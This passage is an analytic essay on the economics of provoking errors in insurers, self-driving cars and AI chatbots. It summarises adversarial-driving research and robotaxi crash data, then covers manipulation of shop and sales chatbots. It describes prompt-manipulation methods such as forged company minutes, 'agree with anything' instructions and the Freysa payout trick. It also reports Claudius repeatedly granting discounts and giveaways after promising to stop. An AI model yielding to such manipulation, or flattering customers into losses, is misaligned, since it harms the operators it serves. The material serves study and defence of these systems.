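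Insurers can deter more fraud by choosing which claims to audit. Schiller adds a detection system that flags suspicious claims, and finds that the fraudulent share depends on how often the system flags honest claims as well as false ones. For example, a system might flag 80% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. With the Wuhan payout and fine, an audit cost of 200 yuan and risk-neutral claimants, the insurer would audit about 62% of the flagged claims and none of the others. The fraudulent share would fall from 10% to 1.4%, and the share of honest claimants who are audited would fall from 49% to 6%. If the system never flagged an honest claimant, fraud would stop even if the insurer could not commit to audits in advance, because it would always gain by auditing a flagged claim.

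Schiller assumes that claimants can't manipulate the flags, but a driver who learns that tailing a robotaxi looks suspicious can wait at a junction instead. Dionne and colleagues assume that fraudsters can suppress some warning signs. They find that the insurer should still audit the most suspicious claims as long as the signs remain informative, though it gets less for its money.

Dionne and colleagues also applied their model to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. The average claim was €1,284, an audit cost €280, and the insurer estimated that 8% of claims were fraudulent. The simple formula, which divides the audit cost by the average claim (c/G), predicts about 22%. Fraud that the insurer never noticed may explain part of the gap. It's also likely that many people won't lie for money even when the odds favour it, which the model allows for by giving each policyholder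 a private moral cost of cheating. At a fraud rate of 8%, auditing a random claim would save about €103 on average and cost €280, so an insurer that had no warning signs of fraud would do better to pay every claim without auditing.

The best policy used thirteen warning signs to choose which claims to audit. It audited 9.23% of all claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. It would have saved €21 million on about 500,000 claims, or 41% of the cost of fraud. These figures come from a calibrated model, not a trial of the policy. The model leaves out deterrence, which should make the true saving larger, but it also assumes that every audit is correct.

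The remaining burden falls on honest policyholders. About 58% of audits in the calculation found fraud, which leaves roughly 19,000 honest people under investigation. Honest drivers with cheap policies would face more suspicion because other people with such policies appear to commit fraud more often. Among customers with no cover for damage to their own cars, the estimated fraud rate was 10%, against 5.8% for a comparison group, and under the best auditing strategy, about 16% of their claims were audited instead of 6%.

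Dionne and colleagues conclude that insurers should carry out some audits that they expect to lose money on, because those audits discourage future fraud. An investigation unit that has to show a profit on each case will skip them.

### Claims that cost money to fake

In *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, Crocker and Morgan (1998) model insurance claims for losses that no audit can measure, such as the pain of a sore neck. Economists call this kind of model costly state falsification. The claimant has suffered a real loss, but only he knows its size, and he can spend money to make it look bigger, for example on extra clinic visits or a lawyer who knows how to document them. The insurer can't check the inflated claim, so its only defence is the way it calculates payments.

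Suppose that inflating a claim by x dollars costs the claimant x²/2,000 dollars, because each extra dollar is harder to document than the last. If the insurer pays every claimed dollar in full, he inflates the claim until faking another dollar would cost him a dollar. He stops at $1,000, having spent $500. If the insurer pays only 70 cents of each extra dollar, he stops at $700, having spent $245. The lower rate roughly halves the money spent on faking, but an honest claimant whose real loss is $1,000 larger than his neighbour's also gets only $700 more.

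*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) applies this reasoning to liability claims, where the risk that the claimant will sue limits how much the insurer can underpay. The paper tests the model on nearly 13,000 American car injury claims, three-quarters of which involved a sprain. The model predicts that insurers will pay less of each extra dollar when an injury is easy to fake. According to the University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*, insurers paid about 71 cents of each extra dollar of financial losses on sprains and 78 cents on injuries such as fractures and burns. They paid 71 cents on claims that included lost wages and 80 cents on those that didn't.

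Including payments for pain and suffering widened the gap. An extra dollar of claimed financial loss then raised the total payment by $1.02 for a sprain and $1.54 for other injuries. Faking medical bills for a fracture would bring a much higher return than faking them for a sprain, but it is far harder.

Hays (2002), in *Study*, reports that an insurers' organisation denied that companies deliberately underpaid. The data fit the model but don't show what the insurers intended. An adjuster who doubts a bill for a sprained neck will also pay less of it, without meaning to discourage the next claimant. People with sprains may also have weaker court cases.

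In Crocker and Morgan's model of falsification, a claimant spends money to exaggerate a loss. A triggerer goes further and spends k to produce a real loss, with real damage and a genuine police report. *Hardball and the soft touch* examines how a claimant can also spend money to make the audit itself more difficult. The New York fraudsters did this cheaply by holding a tarp over their rear window. In the audit model, concealment that raises the cost of checking a robotaxi claim from 20 to 200 yuan would bring the fraudulent share back up from 1% to 10%.

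### One trick, many copies

A fraudster who brakes in front of human motorists meets a different driver each time, and some will stop in time, have a dashcam or confront the fraudster. An operator's self-driving cars usually run the same software, so a manoeuvre that fools one of them in a given situation will probably fool the others. The Wuhan breakdown of March 2026 showed that a single fault can affect much of a fleet at once. More than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the news agency AP.

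The cars' habits are also easy to learn. Wuhan residents nicknamed them "silly radishes", a pun on their Chinese name, because they drove slowly and didn't always react as a person would, according to Fortune (2024). Caution prevents accidents, but a car that reliably brakes or waits is easier to plan around than a less predictable human driver. This brings s in the formula close to 1 once somebody has found a trigger that works.

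Finding it may take time and money. A person looking for a weakness in a robotaxi might spend weeks following cars and noting when they hesitate. With a refund chatbot he might try hundreds of messages from several accounts. Call this search cost D, and let v be the average net gain from each later use, after allowing for the chance of exposure. If he uses the trick n times before the operator patches it, his total profit is

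nv − D.

Suppose someone spends 20,000 to find a fault, then triggers it twice a day for a net gain of 1,000 per attempt. He breaks even after 20 attempts. If the operator patches the fault after a week, he has made 14 attempts and lost 6,000. If the patch takes 30 days, he has made 60 attempts and gained 40,000. The payout, the penalty and the chance of exposure are the same in both cases. An operator that can't stop individual attempts can still make the search unprofitable by patching quickly.

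The same result can be stated in terms of h, the chance that each use reveals the trick. If the operator patches the trick as soon as it is revealed, the triggerer can expect 1/h uses, so searching pays only if v/h exceeds D. In this example, h must be below 5%. If the operator detects one use in ten, the triggerer can expect about ten uses and a loss of 10,000.

Waiting for losses to build up before patching can be a mistake. Suppose a patch costs the operator 60,000 and each use of the trick costs it 2,000. An operator that waits until its losses equal the price of the patch allows 30 uses, and the triggerer ends up 10,000 ahead. Patching after ten uses would leave the triggerer at a loss and discourage the next person from searching, though it would look extravagant to spend 60,000 when losses had reached only 20,000. Dionne and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify audits that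 lose money individually.

How fast an operator can patch a fault depends on the system. An operator can add a rule to a chatbot within hours, but a slightly reworded message may get round it. If the new wording costs only 2,000 to find, two uses recover that cost, so a narrow patch delays further triggering only briefly. A driving fault takes longer to patch because engineers have to check that the fix doesn't cause other accidents. If a robotaxi gave up its lane change whenever a car behind sped up, it would be harder to hit, but other drivers could much more easily keep it out of their lane. Once a good patch exists, the operator can send it to every car, whereas an insurer can't change the habits of a million motorists that way.

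The recording weighs against these attractions and the operator's ability to pay. It lowers the cost of an audit and lets investigators reopen old cases when a new one looks familiar, as the Wuhan police did. This adds a risk to repeated attempts that the formula for a single attempt leaves out. Suppose a driver faces the Wuhan payout and fine, has a 10% chance of exposure each time, and must repay everything he has collected if exposed. His first attempt has an expected gain of 1,555 yuan. After eight successes he has 15,600 yuan to lose along with the fine, and a ninth attempt no longer pays. If investigators couldn't recover the earlier payments, every attempt would have the same expected gain as the first, and he would have no reason to stop.

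A group can avoid that limit by sharing the trick. If 20 people each use it once, together they recover the search cost of 20,000, and no name appears twice in the operator's files. The operator then has to spot the repeated manoeuvre or wording rather than a repeat claimant, which it can do only by comparing records across claimants. Sharing also carries a risk for the group, since each extra person who knows the trick might reveal it.

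There is little evidence so far of reuse against AI systems. The Wuhan driver repeated his manoeuvre on a second robotaxi 13 days after the first, so at least one success encouraged another attempt. Nothing published suggests that he spent much on finding the manoeuvre, and the police stopped him long before he had used it 20 times.

### Where the sums mislead

People act on how likely they think they are to be caught. The Wuhan driver, for example, may never have considered that the car kept a log. With the Wuhan payout and fine, a driver who puts the chance at 5% expects to gain about 1,750 yuan per attempt. If the true chance is 60%, he will lose 420 yuan on average, but he learns this only after the operator's car is damaged. Dionne and colleagues consider claimants who don't know the audit rate and learn about it from fraudsters they have heard about. Their main conclusions hold as long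 as more auditing raises the risk that people perceive. An operator that investigates thoroughly but tells nobody will catch fraudsters but deter few.

Organisers can also pass the penalty to someone else. If a claim pays 10,000 and the penalty is 20,000, an organiser who does everything himself has a break-even rate of 33%. Suppose he instead pays a recruit 1,000 in advance to make the claim and face the penalty. If investigators trace the recruit back to him only one time in ten, his expected penalty on exposure falls to 2,000 and his break-even rate rises to 75%.

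The recruit gets a bad deal. A fee of 1,000 covers a penalty of 20,000 only if the chance of exposure is 5% or less. If the true chance is 50%, he should ask for 10,000, which is the whole payout, and the scheme would collapse. The scheme relies on recruits who misjudge the risk or badly need the cash. Publicity about convicted passengers could therefore hurt an organiser even if he doesn't fear prosecution himself. Someone exploiting a refund chatbot could use the same method by paying people to lend their accounts.

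Delay also makes a penalty less of a deterrent. The New Orleans lawyer who bought staged crashes was sentenced nearly a decade after some of them. To someone who values money a year from now at a sixth less than money today, a penalty nine years away matters about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

Conscience discourages some people from triggering failures for profit. Lammers and Schiller (2010) point out that the two main economic models, auditing and falsification, assume selfish claimants. The European insurer's fraud rate suggests that this assumption overstates how many people will cheat. The average person's honesty may matter less for an operator than for a car insurer, because a few unscrupulous people are enough to exploit a trick that works on every copy of a system.

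The model is also of little use against people who don't want money. In June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles smashed or burned at least six Waymos, which they regarded as symbols of a surveillance state, according to Fortune's Chinese edition. That was vandalism, but the activists who stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, also for a political purpose, did exploit how the cars behave. Such people file no claim, so an insurer has nothing to audit or refuse, and a public prosecution may bring them the attention they want. An operator can still reduce the damage by making cars that recover quickly when blocked.

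## Provoking driving errors with lawful-looking behaviour

The Wuhan driver damaged his own taxi and left a recording of himself speeding up. He would have been safer if he had kept to the traffic rules and the robotaxi had made the mistake. Computer scientists have built programs that search for lawful manoeuvres that cause such mistakes, so that developers can fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Most of the searching happens in simulators, and the results give a rough estimate of s, the chance that a trigger works, for use in the break-even formula.

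### Scoring a crash by who is to blame

In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) started with a driving program, the victim, that had learned to change lanes safely on a simulated three-lane highway. They added an attacker car and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher score. The attacker could see the positions and speeds of nearby cars and what the victim was about to do, but not how the victim's software made its decisions.

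The attacker earned one point if the victim caused a crash and did nothing to avoid it, and half a point if the victim was at fault but braked hard or abandoned its lane change. It lost the same amounts when the other car was at fault. To assign fault, Zhang and colleagues used three rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye that turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The rules forbid hitting anyone from behind, cutting in recklessly, and taking a right of way that nobody has given.

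In a million simulated drives with ten cars on the road, the victim caused 51 crashes when the attacker was absent and 1,172 when it was present. Even then, the victim caused a crash in only about one drive in 850. The attacker was also bad at avoiding blame, since it was at fault in at least 656 further crashes.

In 1,076 of the 1,172 crashes that the victim caused, the other car was the attacker. This would suit a fraudster, because a driver can claim for a crash that someone else caused. However, in 504 of the 1,172, two cars moved into the middle lane from opposite sides. Following Chinese traffic law, the study puts most of the blame on the car coming from the left. Where the law splits the blame evenly, those crashes would pay a fraudster much less.

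The victim was vulnerable partly because its training had penalised every collision equally, whoever caused it. In one episode it could either hit the car ahead or be hit by the car behind, and it hit the car ahead. Developers could penalise at-fault crashes more heavily, which would protect the operator's money but not necessarily the people in the cars.

### Acero

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) set the attacker a harder task in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*. Their program, Acero, steers a simulated car and tries to make a nearby self-driving car break a safety requirement. Acero's car must do this while obeying the traffic rules and without touching anything.

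The attacker must satisfy seven constraints: obey signals and speed limits, stay on the correct side of the road, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance when following, keep a safe distance when changing lanes, never press the brake and accelerator together, and never brake, accelerate or steer too sharply. The last constraint rules out brake-checking (braking hard in front of someone for no reason).

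The victim has seven requirements to meet, which Song and colleagues took from American federal safety standards. For those that concern collisions, Acero calculates how much time the victim has to spare:

margin = gap ÷ closing speed − time needed to stop.

If the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, a collision is three seconds away, so a car that needs two and a half seconds to stop has a margin of half a second. Acero repeatedly tries small changes to the attacker's driving, discards any that break a constraint and keeps the one that shrinks the margin most. For the two requirements about where the victim may drive, it uses the distance to the forbidden area as the margin instead.

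Song and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Openpilot and Autoware. Openpilot steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Autoware aims to drive without supervision within a defined area. They ran 1,000 tests for each requirement, half of them with extra traffic and varied weather.

| Requirement | System | Violations in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | openpilot | 101 |
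| Follow the car in front safely | openpilot | 118 |
| Keep out of forbidden areas, such as pavements | Autoware | 0 |
| React to static obstacles | Autoware | 14 |
| React to cars that cut in | Autoware | 57 |
| React to oncoming vehicles that stray across | Autoware | 22 |
| React to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 29 |

Acero succeeded 219 times against openpilot and 122 times against Autoware, or in about 5% of all tests. Many of the successes were variations on the same path, and Song and colleagues grouped them into 28 kinds. The victim hit another vehicle in 57.8% of the successes, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a static object such as a road sign in 7%. In the rest, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything. Autoware never entered a forbidden area because it fixes its route before setting off.

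In 13 of the 28 kinds, the attacker's car blocked the victim's view. In one openpilot crash, the car in front briefly hid a bend in the road. Openpilot keeps only a short history of camera images, so it drove straight into a wall. A human driver would probably have remembered the bend and slowed down. Extra cameras would make the view harder to block, and a longer image history should also help.

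Another ten kinds came from errors in interpreting sensor data. In one test, Autoware predicted that the attacker would turn, but attached that prediction to a stopped police car and drove into it, expecting it to move. Developers can reduce such errors by training the software on erratic movements. In the last five kinds, all against Autoware, the car detected everything correctly but planned badly. One of these attacks worked because a setting for slowing down near obstacles was zero by default, and it failed when Song and colleagues changed the setting.

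A manoeuvre that worked once often failed when repeated. Song and colleagues replayed one attack of each kind in 14 types of weather, and the attacks worked about 37% of the time against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. When they also added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's steering, braking and acceleration, to imitate a human driver, the attacks worked about a quarter of the time.

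A success rate of one in four is a weak deterrent if failed attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs 100 yuan in fuel and time, and the payout and fine are those from Wuhan, cutting the success rate s from 1 to a quarter lowers the break-even detection rate only from 47% to 39%. A low success rate would deter drivers much more if the operator checked its logs for suspicious near misses, because a failed attempt could then also expose the driver.

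Acero's constraints protect the attacker but also remove the usual payoff, because a driver whose car hasn't been hit has no damage to claim for. To make money, he would need an accomplice riding in either the victim vehicle or the car it hits. The New Orleans ring had plenty of people willing to ride in a car that was about to crash, but each was also a potential witness.

### A line of cars on cruise control

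*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) simulates four cars travelling in single file on a highway too busy for anyone to change lanes. The attacker drives the lead car, and the other three use adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap in traffic. The attacker wants to make two of the followers collide with each other without hitting the attacker's car.

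In traffic, each follower calculates its acceleration as

a = K₁ × (gap − target gap) + K₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed),

where K₁ and K₂ are fixed tuning numbers. A car that drops too far back speeds up, and one that is closing in brakes. The formula takes no account of anything beyond the car directly ahead, so the third car in the line doesn't start to brake until the second has slowed. If the gaps are short, a car further back can run out of room.

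In an earlier version, D4, the attacker had to follow a fixed pattern and could choose only the pattern's timing and strength. D4+ lets the attacker speed up and slow down freely, then smooths the result so that the driving looks less suspicious. D4+ found several thousand crashes, including some from manoeuvres that the fixed patterns did not allow.

A longer gap gave the best protection. The attacker was least successful when the followers kept at least 11 metres apart, although at higher speeds it sometimes succeeded at longer distances. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the slowest speed tested, a car covers 11 metres in about half a second. Drivers commonly learn to leave two seconds, which is 40 metres at that speed. By that standard the simulated cars were all tailgating, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a fleet that keeps a normal distance. The drawback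 of a longer gap is that other drivers will move into it.

D4+ counts an attempt as a failure if the car behind hits the attacker. In the tests with fixed patterns, this was the usual outcome when the cars were very close together. A fraudster would count it as a success, since the law normally presumes the driver behind is at fault. The collisions between followers in those tests were mostly gentle, with an average speed difference of 6 to 9 km/h. Such a bump does little visible damage but can still support a claim for a sore neck.

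One reason to target automated cars instead of human drivers is that the same trick works on many copies. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues add that the attacker can be more confident that the car behind won't hit him.

### Boxes and screens

An attacker can provoke driving errors without driving. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for everyday objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, that would make a self-driving car give up. They tested three planners from two open-source systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo.

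To distinguish excessive caution from reasonable caution, the researchers wrote down conditions under which a car should carry on. A car should stop for a box in the middle of its lane, for example, but not for one entirely off the road. Their program then moved objects around within those conditions until a planner failed to do so. It found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from its destination in some other way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

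The box flaw in Apollo came from a sensible precaution. The planner adds a fixed safety margin around every obstacle, then compares the remaining width with the width of the car. Boxes on both sides of a lane can leave plenty of room for the car but too little once the planner adds the margins, so it classifies the road as blocked. The car then stays stopped for as long as the boxes are there. A planner that used a smaller margin at walking pace could creep past, as a human driver would.

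In another of their tests, a car gave up a lane change it needed to make because of a vehicle behind it that was staying in its lane. The Wuhan driver caused a crash by closing in on a robotaxi as it changed lanes. With a more cautious planner, the robotaxi would only have stayed in the wrong lane.

A stranded robotaxi doesn't create an insurance claim for the person who left the boxes. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company or someone with a political motive might benefit. An operator can also send help, although this doesn't always work quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It called for remote assistance twice, which made things worse, and eventually a road crew had to come. The trip took more than ten minutes longer than it should have.

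*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, a system that puts a display on the back of a vehicle driving in front of the victim's. The display shows patterns that cause the victim's driving model to steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera watches how the victim's vehicle responds, and software changes the pattern to correct its steering. The lead vehicle gradually draws the victim off its route and towards a place the attacker has chosen.

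In simulation, the attack worked on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models, both relying mainly on a front camera. The attack was harder on routes with more junctions because the victim kept trying to return to its original route. On one route tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, heavy rain and sunset glare made the attack fail in three. The victim otherwise drove normally. It never ran a red light, but it failed to stop fully at two stop signs.

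Sun and colleagues also tested the patterns indoors with model cars, using a phone as the screen. The patterns turned the target car left and right on demand, but that car was only trying to go straight. The test therefore showed that a screen can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but not that it can divert one across a city.

A filter that smooths out suspicious patches in the camera image reduced the number of short routes on which the attack succeeded from 13 of 14 to 9. The benefit was smaller than this suggests, because in four of the five failed attacks the victim still covered 98–99% of the attacker's route. Sun and colleagues recommend checking the camera's readings against maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. If these show that the car should have turned left at the last junction, it can stop and request help, even when the image on the screen is convincing.

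An attacker would probably profit from this through robbery. Sun and colleagues mention passengers who don't know the city and vans carrying cash. A screen would be a poor choice for someone seeking compensation because the victim's camera records the strange patterns. An investigator might accept that a driver braked out of nervousness, but would struggle to find an innocent reason for a display that changes whenever the car behind drifts off course.

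### From the simulator to a commercial fleet

Acero needs to run the victim's software thousands of times in private. Anyone can download openpilot or Autoware, but Waymo doesn't publish its driving software. Someone searching for a weakness in a Waymo would have to do it on public roads, in front of the cameras, with a real chance of getting hurt. This greatly raises the search cost D. Secrecy gives only partial protection, since JackZebra's patterns also worked fairly well on related models that Sun and colleagues had not used to design them.

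The simulated cars also lacked automatic emergency braking, which many real cars have, because none of the simulators available to Song and colleagues supported it. They accept that it might have prevented some of the collisions, but add that such systems often miss pedestrians and cyclists, and that a sudden stop can cause a crash with the car behind.

Using several types of sensor should help most against tricks that depend on what a camera sees. A lidar detects a screen as the flat back of a vehicle, whatever the screen shows. Sensors around the car and on its roof make it harder to block the car's view, and blocked views caused almost half the kinds of attack that Acero found. But extra sensors don't help if the planner won't pass boxes that the sensors have already detected correctly. Planning flaws therefore seem the most likely to exist in commercial fleets too. Wan and colleagues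 confirmed the box flaw in what was then the latest version of Apollo, though the planner in Baidu's own robotaxis may differ from the public one.

Some evidence comes from cars that people can buy. Song and colleagues cite a 2020 video in which a passing car made a Tesla on Autopilot steer off the road until the driver took over. The other driver was inconsiderate but apparently meant no harm. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published methods of fooling sign recognition on commercial systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall the methods did much worse than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker has to keep it hidden the whole time. Openpilot lacked that kind of memory when it lost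 track of the bend.

Waymo's crash record also suggests that the simplest scheme, braking in front of a car so that it hits you, would rarely work on a robotaxi. According to Webull's report of the IIHS study, Waymos were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the vehicle ahead. But nobody was trying to cause a crash during most of the study's about 50 million driverless miles, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than that figure implies.

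### A former contractor and an impatient public

On 30 January 2020, a car swerved in front of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and braked to a stop on a road with a 45 mph limit. The Waymo ran into it, and the Waymo's driver went to hospital with injuries that were not life-threatening. Police arrested a 31-year-old man whose job as a vehicle operator for a Waymo contractor had ended nearly a year earlier. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo* reports that, according to investigators, he admitted brake-checking the Waymo.

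The man staged the collision, probably out of resentment, and there is no sign that he wanted compensation. Waymo called him "disgruntled", according to KSL, which put the estimated damage to the van at $3,500. The Waymo was in manual mode, so any driving error was a human's, and we can't tell from the crash how the software would have reacted. The case does show how a fleet can gather evidence. Police had video from the car in the crash and from a second Waymo nearby, ABC15 reports, and people in the first car told them that he had been driving recklessly around Waymos on purpose.

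Far more people exploit self-driving cars in a smaller way, by making them wait. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning scholar, predicted this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He modelled a street crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. Roughly, a pedestrian steps out when the time saved is worth more than the chance of being hit multiplied by the harm. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, that chance is close to zero and they have no reason to wait. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to benefit and self-driving cars to become slow in busy areas.

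Drivers have behaved much as the model predicts pedestrians will. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers "bullied" the companies' self-driving cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of the cars' caution.

Drivers in these cases gain a few seconds and nobody files a claim, so audits can't deter them. Their behaviour still matters for fraud because it lets them learn how the cars react. A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo every morning may soon know when it will brake, and he looks like any other impatient commuter. Operators can make their cars more assertive, for instance by having them edge forward to signal that they are about to go. But operators can't credibly threaten to hit anyone, and a more assertive car will sometimes move when the other driver isn't going to stop.

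### Drivers who flee

A large share of the drivers who were in crashes with Waymos in Phoenix fled, whereas one would expect people who crash into robotaxis for compensation to stay and give their details. The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports an analysis of 88 crashes between September 2020 and December 2024, in 43 of which the other driver fled while the Waymo stayed. Per mile driven, the police received 2.4 times as many hit-and-run reports involving Waymos as involving the county's human drivers.

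Waymo objects that it may report such incidents to the police more consistently than other people do. This could account for much of the difference, because a motorist who finds a small scrape often doesn't report it. Experts also suggested that drivers are confused about what to do when there is nobody to talk to. In 2022 a driver who had hit a Waymo in a car park walked up to it holding her licence and registration, found no one to give them to and left.

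Drivers who flee also seem to run little risk. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found that most of the cases went unsolved. In one, a passenger had photographed the number plate, but the police never received the video they had asked for and the case went inactive. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order. A claimant, unlike a driver who flees, has to deal with the company itself, which already has the recording.

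The 43 drivers who left were almost certainly not seeking compensation for themselves, but that tells us nothing about the motives of the drivers who stayed in the other 45 crashes (51% of the total). Findings of fault are more informative, since a driver who wants money from Waymo needs Waymo to be at fault. The Arizona cycling-law blog post *what happens when a waymo is at fault in a crash* quotes a review by the broadcaster AZFamily of 71 police-documented crashes. Officers found that the Waymo was not at fault in 87% of them. Another driver might have had a good claim in the remaining crashes, about nine in total, but ordinary software mistakes could easily account for all of these.

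Waymo's low crash rate is also evidence against widespread staging. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were in 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix. If many people had been running into them for money, the gap should have been smaller. The high rate of hit-and-runs is compatible with this, because the cars can have few crashes in total even if the other driver leaves after an unusually large share of them.

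None of these figures rules out a scheme run by passengers. In the San Bernardino case, the accomplice who hit the ride-hailing car was supposed to flee, and the passengers made the claims. The Phoenix records would list such a crash as a hit-and-run. Some of the 43 don't fit the pattern, since at least one of the Waymos was empty and an accomplice would be unlikely to photograph the fleeing car's number plate for the police. The published figures don't show how many of the others carried passengers who later claimed for injuries.

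The Phoenix records also stop at the end of 2024, so they would not include a scheme that began in 2025. They leave out any claim that people settled with the company without calling the police. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, 92 million of them in Phoenix. There are now many more cars on the road, and people have had more time to learn how they behave.

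## Provoking errors with words and documents

Someone who wants to provoke an error in a system that reads text can keep trying from home, whereas provoking a driving error requires going out on the road in front of the cameras. He can argue with the system openly, hide instructions in something it will read, or prepare a document or photograph so that the system misjudges the contents. The loss usually falls on the shop when its chatbot gives a bad discount, on the insurer when an assessment is wrong, and on the user when their own agent makes a bad purchase.

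### Talking a shop into a loss

The best-documented attempts at persuasion took place in a store whose owner tolerated them. For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Its customers, Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make it misbehave.

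According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked Claudius, the AI model running the shop, into numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of cubes that it then sold at a loss. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to agree.

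This way of profiting takes fewer steps than any in motor insurance. The customer pays less than the item is worth and the shop loses the difference, without a claim, a police report or an adjuster.

The December follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a better-run business. Anthropic switched to newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, made it research prices before quoting them, and added an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and the shop began to make money. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic gives more credit for the improvement to the required price research than to Cash. The customers had also grown tired of asking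 for deals and moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price.

In November 2025 Anthropic lent the system, Claudius, to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom for three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, describes what happened in an article carried by To Vima. Claudius kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut all its prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation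 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

A newer model, with Cash in charge, resisted for a while. The reporter behind the Soviet story then produced a forged company document and forged minutes in which the board suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the papers, though a human manager would probably have phoned the owner first, and everything was free again.

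Anthropic and Andon Labs said the long chat history might have made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals, and Anthropic said it had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. A commercial shop might therefore do better. The journalists had permission, so they risked no penalty. Although both trials are good evidence of how easily customers could exploit such a shop, they are weak evidence of how many would do so.

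### Offers that nobody honoured

In December 2023 a man named Bakke told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to call every answer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*. A fully loaded Tahoe cost over $76,000. Bakke got publicity but no car, because the chatbot couldn't complete a sale and, according to a report in the database, the dealership did not honour the offer.

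A British case from February 2026 was more serious because the customer apparently wanted the goods. The owner of a small online shop described it on Reddit, and his post is the only source. The chatbot he used to answer questions overnight had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour with it, had it demonstrate its arithmetic and steered the conversation towards percentage discounts on an imaginary order. According to dev.ua, the chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The shop's checkout rejected the code. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts that the customer then paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. He threatened to sue when the owner wouldn't deliver. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

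If £8,000 was the full price, the discount was worth £6,400 for an hour's chat. Because the code failed, the owner had time to ask whether the deal was legally binding before he shipped anything.

An operator that treats every surprising offer as a trick will also wrong honest people. In June 2026 The Drive reported that a Canadian dealership's chatbot had offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used BMW. After a mix-up by an employee, the chatbot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealer would pay. Nothing suggests that Giacomelli coaxed it into the error. The dealership reinstated the offer only after CBC News called.

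### A price on persuasion

The Freysa contest of November 2024 paid whoever could talk an AI agent into releasing its prize money. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the prize, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. After 482 messages from 195 people, one player won $47,316.05. According to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*, the player used the winning message to persuade the model that the function for paying money out was meant for receiving it, and then to offer a $100 contribution. The model called the function, and the software sent the player the whole prize.

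The organisers had agreed to pay, so the contest was closer to a bug bounty than to deliberate triggering. Losing players funded much of the prize. The contest is a useful example because each attempt had a known price. By the end, a message cost $444.36. The prize was about $47,000 and there was no penalty for failure, so a message was worth sending if it had a better than 0.9% chance of working, even after other people had failed hundreds of times.

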